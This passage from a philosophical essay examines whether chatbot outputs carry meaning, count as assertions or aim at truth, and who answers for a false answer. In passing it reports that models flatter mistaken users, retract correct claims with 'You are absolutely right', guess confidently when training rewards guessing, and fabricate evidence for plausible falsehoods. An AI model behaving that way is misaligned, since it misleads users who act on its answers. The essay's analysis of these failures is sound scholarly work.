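Something similar happens in an LLM. During training it learns to represent "racket" one way near "serve" and "fault" and another way near "din" and "banging", because this improves its predictions. When a chatbot prints an ambiguous word, researchers can in principle find out which representation was active. This gives a possible answer to the question about "bat" that doesn't rely on the model's intentions or the reader's. There is strong evidence that LLMs distinguish the senses of words. The further claim that these representations play the same role as entries in a human mental dictionary is more theoretical.

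Stone and Stojnić think a chatbot only has to act in accord with the conventions of English, not take part in them as people do. A chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules. They treat pronouns similarly. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the sentence describes Liz's response to the tickling, and to Stanley if it compares what Phil and Liz did. They argue that rules of the language link each reading to its referent, so the link doesn't have to come from the speaker's intention.

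They can therefore say that a correct theory of human language applies to chatbots unchanged, but only if that theory is their own. By their own account, the dominant view of human speech gives intentions the role that their theory gives to lexical selection and linguistic rules, so anyone who holds the dominant view will find it harder to extend to chatbots.

### Can an LLM's states be about the world?

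On all these accounts, the model depends on people for its meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether its internal states could have original content, which would not depend on anyone's interpretation. They use an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more entries. An LLM turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and seems to face the same problem.

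Researchers call several different things "grounding", and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the only one that solves the problem is a link between a representation and the thing it is about. Linking a word to stored images, other words or a database only links one representation to another. Adding a camera to a model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

They set two conditions. First, the state must carry information about the thing because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, a history of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Without that function, the state could not be wrong. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives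 the same two conditions from a later version of the work and notes that they do not require direct causal contact with the world.

LLMs can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, researchers showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it then did well at producing codes it had not been shown for other colours. Its training text must have carried information about how colours are related. The second condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next word is a task about words. But developers also train models on human ratings, and if raters reward true answers, the model's states may acquire the function of tracking the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some LLMs, particularly those trained on human feedback, meet the requirements for original content. They do not claim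 that these models understand language or perform linguistic acts.

Grindrod finds it odd that so much depends on a comparatively minor stage of training, when the earlier stage produced most of the model's abilities. This objection is not decisive, because a short period of training could give a state a new function. A bigger worry is that, as Stone and Stojnić report, raters often prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user to one that corrects the mistake. The states may therefore have acquired the function of pleasing people at least as much as that of tracking the world.

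### What Borg can accept

Borg can accept the second premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, since she leaves open whether LLMs have intentions, but she has to reject the first. Grindrod's account is the closest to hers. It uses her distinction between setting up a convention and following one, and it relies on Millikan, whose work she praises. It also explains how a summary that nobody reads could have meaning, which would be impossible if all its meaning were ersatz.

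Lederman and Mahowald's account of inheritance is compatible with Borg's view but stricter than what she said in Tartu. If a program assembled a well-constructed sentence at random, they would still call it meaningless. Her remark about wind shaping the sand into "dog" suggests that she would agree. If so, an output must be well constructed and also have the right connection to people's use of the language. She need not attribute intentions to the model, except perhaps to explain invented names.

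Borg can also accept Stone and Stojnić's answer to the problem of ambiguity, and their rules for pronouns involve the kind of context-sensitivity that her theory allows. But they disagree with her about how words first get their meanings. She traces the meaning of "dog" to beings who intended to use it for dogs, whereas they deny that the intention of the person who coins a word fixes its meaning, even when the word is new.

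Borg's claim about the outputs does not depend on whether Coelho Mollo and Millière are right. Even if they are wrong, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can have its ordinary English meaning when a chatbot prints it. If they are right, some models have states that are about Madrid, which at least partly answers one of the questions she leaves open.

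## Should a chatbot's output be treated as an assertion?

An actor who cries "The theatre is on fire!" in a play utters a meaningful sentence without asserting it, so the audience has no reason to leave. An usher who interrupts the play to say the same thing does assert it. He presents it as true, and people can blame him if there is no fire. Borg's claim that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful does not settle whether they are assertions.

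Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, describes the difference with three terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In a phatic act, a speaker produces words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows which word is the noun and which is the verb can do this with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means. In a locutionary act, the speaker also understands the sentence, and so says that the dog barks. In an illocutionary act, the speaker does something further, such as asserting, claiming or reporting that the dog barks, and is committed to its being true.

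Green argues that LLMs perform at least phatic acts, since they are sensitive to grammar, and that words keep their ordinary meaning in such acts. For example, a person can say something true in Swahili without understanding it. Green is responding to Steffen Koch, who argued that names in LLM output refer to people and things through a causal chain leading back to the original naming. Green considers this needlessly controversial, and also too narrow because words like "every" and "might" do not name anything. But sensitivity to grammar may not be enough to settle what the words mean, as the imagined language with English grammar but different meanings suggests. Green can add that developers build these machines to convey information in an existing language.

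Green takes no position on whether LLMs perform illocutionary acts. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists many authors who say that chatbots make assertions, but also describes an objection from Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to deciding whether to say what one believes. Mallory explains the reasoning in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023): someone can assert a thing sincerely only if they could have chosen to assert it insincerely, and a machine has no will to choose with. An enthusiast might accept this and call the output "quasi-assertion", but still hold that it passes on information in fundamentally the same way as assertion. It then matters whether users can rely on a chatbot as they would on a person.

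### Borg on trusting a conversational partner

Borg thinks a user cannot treat a chatbot's output as an assertion. She told Mölder that to treat someone as a good conversational partner, she has to assume they are mostly aiming to tell her the truth. She explains why this matters in *What Is It to Be Responsible for What You Say?* (2024). If you want a cookie and someone says "There are cookies in the jar", you go to the jar only because you assume they are telling the truth.

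Borg then says in the interview that nobody can assume this about an LLM, because its operating aim is "to convince, to say what is predictable and likely". What is likely can differ from what is true. She concludes that people should use and enjoy LLMs but not trust them, and should check for themselves when the matter is important.

Convincing people is a different aim from predicting text. A model trained only to predict text would continue a conspiracy theorist's blog with more of the same, whether or not it convinced anyone. Training a model on people's rankings of answers comes closer to rewarding what convinces them. This distinction doesn't undermine Borg's argument, since either aim can lead away from the truth.

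Borg does not mention assertion when she discusses LLMs in the interview. Her advice not to trust them doesn't settle whether their outputs are assertions, since a notorious liar makes assertions even though we don't trust her. Borg does address the question in a forthcoming paper, probably the one in *Inquiry*, which Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote in *Going Whole Hog*. She observes there that LLMs mix plausible falsehoods with truths and fabricate evidence for them. She takes this to show that "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth", and says that we should therefore not count the outputs as assertions, although they are meaningful.

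Borg's appeal to a norm explains why liars are not a counterexample. Liars break a rule that applies to them, whereas on Borg's view the rule does not apply to an LLM's output. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a similar diagnosis but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its example is a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. The paper counts this as a bad assertion, because anyone who asserts something presents themselves as being in a position to know it.

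Both sides need to say what makes a norm apply to a chatbot. If the norm comes from what its training rewarded, Borg has a good case. If it comes from what users expect, the norm looks more like truth, since someone who asks when a meeting is wants the right time and will complain about a wrong one.

### Does ChatGPT aim at truth?

Cappelen and Dever reject Borg's description of the aim. Their short argument is that ChatGPT is obviously competent with language, so if competence requires a concept of truth, ChatGPT has one. This will persuade only people who already accept that ChatGPT is competent. Their longer argument depends on how things come to have aims.

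A heart has the aim of circulating blood because of evolution, and an orange juicer that of extracting juice because its designers intended it to. Cappelen and Dever think that neither explanation fits ChatGPT well, but that its training can play a similar role. Training carries numerical settings that score well into the next round and gradually eliminates those that score badly. The text used for scoring came from people who were mostly trying to say true things. Their millions of separate intentions produced a largely true body of text, and training on it produced a network whose states, in Cappelen and Dever's view, aim to track the truth. They compare this to how children pick up truth-telling from the speech around them.

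However, the score measures how well the model predicts the text. If most of the training text repeats a popular mistake, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, settings that predict the mistake will score better than settings that predict the correction. This kind of training seems to give the model the aim of matching what people write, which leads to the truth only so far as people write the truth. Cappelen and Dever could answer that a child surrounded by the same mistake would also repeat it, and we would still say that the child aimed at truth. But the child might later see a photograph from the Moon and change her mind, whereas the model has only the text during this stage of training.

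They also reply directly to Borg that most theorists think people aim at truth, even though people are biased and irrational and talk a good deal of nonsense. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from a chatbot's errors. People also invent evidence for false claims, so doing this can't show by itself that a speaker has no concern for truth. Borg's argument from what developers reward in training is stronger, though what they reward has changed since she gave the interview.

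### Training for truth

Borg told Mölder in 2024 that programmers would find the problem very hard to solve because truth is "a very difficult notion to operationalise". To operationalise it, they would have to find something that correlates with truth and that a training procedure can measure. Neither the likelihood of a word nor a person's preference between two answers is a reliable measure of truth.

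For some questions, a computer can check whether an answer is correct. A program that adds Turing's two numbers can reject the slightly wrong answer that would pass in the imitation game, and reward only the right one. Developers now train models this way on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can compare the answer with the correct one or run the code to see if it works. Models also write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a computer checks every step, and in 2026 they solved major open problems this way. Borg's premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about truth.

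It still holds for much of what people ask chatbots. A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows, but someone has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. No proof can establish when a meeting starts, so the model needs access to an accurate calendar. When historians disagree about why a war began, developers have no answer key and must rely on people's judgements. A rater who doesn't know the answer may reward whatever sounds best. *The Polite Liar* argues that training on human feedback builds in politeness to users and indifference to truth.

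Even questions with checkable answers can encourage overconfidence. If a correct answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. A user who sees only the guess cannot tell how uncertain it was.

Another possibility is to look inside the model. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) describes an experiment on two LLaMA models in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity in one direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false. The paper concludes that advanced chatbots probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs, and it suggests treating these chatbots as "proto-asserters", since being a believer may be a matter of degree. If developers could reliably detect such states,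 they might penalise a model for output that contradicts them. The model would then be more sincere, which is relevant to Williams's objection, but its output would still be false whenever the internal state was mistaken.

The machine-checked proofs also fit Borg's practical advice, which is to use the output and check it. A mathematician who runs a model's proof through a checker relies on the checker and need not assume that the model was aiming at the truth. Where training has made a model very reliable, as it may in arithmetic, users have good reason to believe its answers without checking each one. They can do so without treating the model as a conversational partner, because they have the same reason to believe a calculator, which nobody thinks is one.

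### Learning from make-believe

If chatbots do not assert anything, one might wonder how people learn from them. Mallory thinks people learn from them by playing a game of make-believe. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he holds that the outputs are literally meaningless, but he also holds that they are meaningful within the game.

He takes the idea from the American philosopher Kendall Walton, who used it to explain fiction. A banana can serve as a dagger in a play, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, if you ask Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and it answers "Ouagadougou", you can learn a fact by imagining that someone has told you so. How much you should believe the answer depends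 on how reliable the system is, as with a scientific instrument.

The main alternative to Mallory's view is that people who talk to chatbots are deluded. The classic example is ELIZA, a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was imagining a listener while knowing there was none, though he accepts that some users really are deluded.

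It is plausible that people who talk to ELIZA are playing a game, but someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine and means to act on the answer doesn't seem to be. Mallory can reply that comparing Italy to a boot has practical uses too, but people who make that comparison know that Italy is not a boot, whereas many chatbot users may have no settled view about whether they are talking to anyone.

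Borg could accept half of Mallory's account. She could say that the sentence really means that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, and that the user only pretends that somebody has asserted it. She does not propose this herself, but it would let her compare a chatbot to a petrol gauge, from which a driver can learn something without the gauge asserting it, while holding that the chatbot's words have their ordinary meaning.

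### Who answers for a false answer?

Borg's work on assertion concentrates on responsibility. Her 2021 chapter with Patrick Connolly, "Exploring Linguistic Liability", is about the practice of holding speakers liable for the truth of what they say. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, if the content turns out to be false, others may sanction the speaker or judge them unreliable or devious.

Which content a speaker is responsible for depends on the exchange. In *What Is It to Be Responsible for What You Say?* Borg distinguishes strict liability, which attaches to the literal content and is all or nothing, from conversational liability, which attaches to anything else the speaker conveys and comes in degrees. If a friend turns down lunch by saying "the train leaves at 11am", it hardly matters that the train leaves at 10.56. If an employee on the railway's enquiry line says the same words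 and you miss the train, you have good reason to feel aggrieved.

The law draws similar distinctions. Borg (2017) argues in *Explanatory roles for minimal content* that perjury depends on the literal content of what a witness said, whereas defamation can also depend on what a speaker implied. In 2012 the High Court in London quashed the conviction of Paul Chambers, who had tweeted that he would blow up an airport if it did not reopen in time for his flight. The court did not hold him to his literal words and found no serious threat in the tweet.

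This theory can be applied to a chatbot, though Borg does not do so in these works. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the next train to London, and it prints "The train leaves at 11am". The user tells a friend, who misses the train because it leaves at 10.56. Like the caller to the enquiry line, the user wanted information to act on, so the strict standard seems appropriate, and the answer fails it.

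It is hard to hold the model responsible for its output. We can call it unreliable, but that doesn't make it responsible, since we also call clocks unreliable. Borg told Mölder that it is difficult to imagine having concepts like blame and responsibility without thinking of ourselves as responsive to reasons, and she leaves open whether LLMs are agents. She also remarked that LLMs very often reply "You are absolutely right" when users tell them they are wrong. If a chatbot retracts a claim just as readily when the user is mistaken, its retraction shows little response to reasons.

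In Borg's theory of assertion, competent speakers' judgements of liability determine what someone has asserted, and this content need not match anything in the speaker's mind. The theory is about which content a speaker has asserted, and it assumes that there is a speaker who can bear the responsibility. It therefore does not imply that chatbots would begin to make assertions if enough people held them liable.

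The company that made the chatbot can bear responsibility, but nobody there said anything about the train. If the chatbot is general-purpose, the company is more like a clockmaker whose clock runs slow. If the railway put the chatbot on its website to answer timetable questions, passengers could reasonably treat the answer as the railway's own statement, as they would an employee's.

American lawyers are still working out what AI companies owe their users. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech* describes an essay by the legal scholar Jane Bambauer on whether these companies have a duty of reasonable care, which they must have to be found negligent. Many prominent lawsuits instead claim that the product was defective, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, which also points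 out that a developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot review every sentence before it appears. A claim that a product was defective does not require anyone to have asserted anything.

Defamation is closer to Borg's kind of liability, because it concerns what a statement says about someone. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that a court that applies the usual test for defaming a public figure to a chatbot's output has in effect treated the output as capable of defaming. But neither of the two American cases the paper discusses, Garcia and Walters, decided whether the constitutional protection of speech covers such output.

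The user's position is the clearest. When he told his friend that the train leaves at 11, he made an assertion, and he is liable for it wherever he got the information. If he had said "ChatGPT says it leaves at 11", his words would have been literally true. He would still have had some conversational liability, because the friend would assume he thought the answer worth acting on. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), argues that people should not share such text as if someone had written it, because readers care about the thinking behind the words. Borg's theory gives another reason to say where the text came from, since a user who passes it on as his own is strictly liable for claims he may never have checked.
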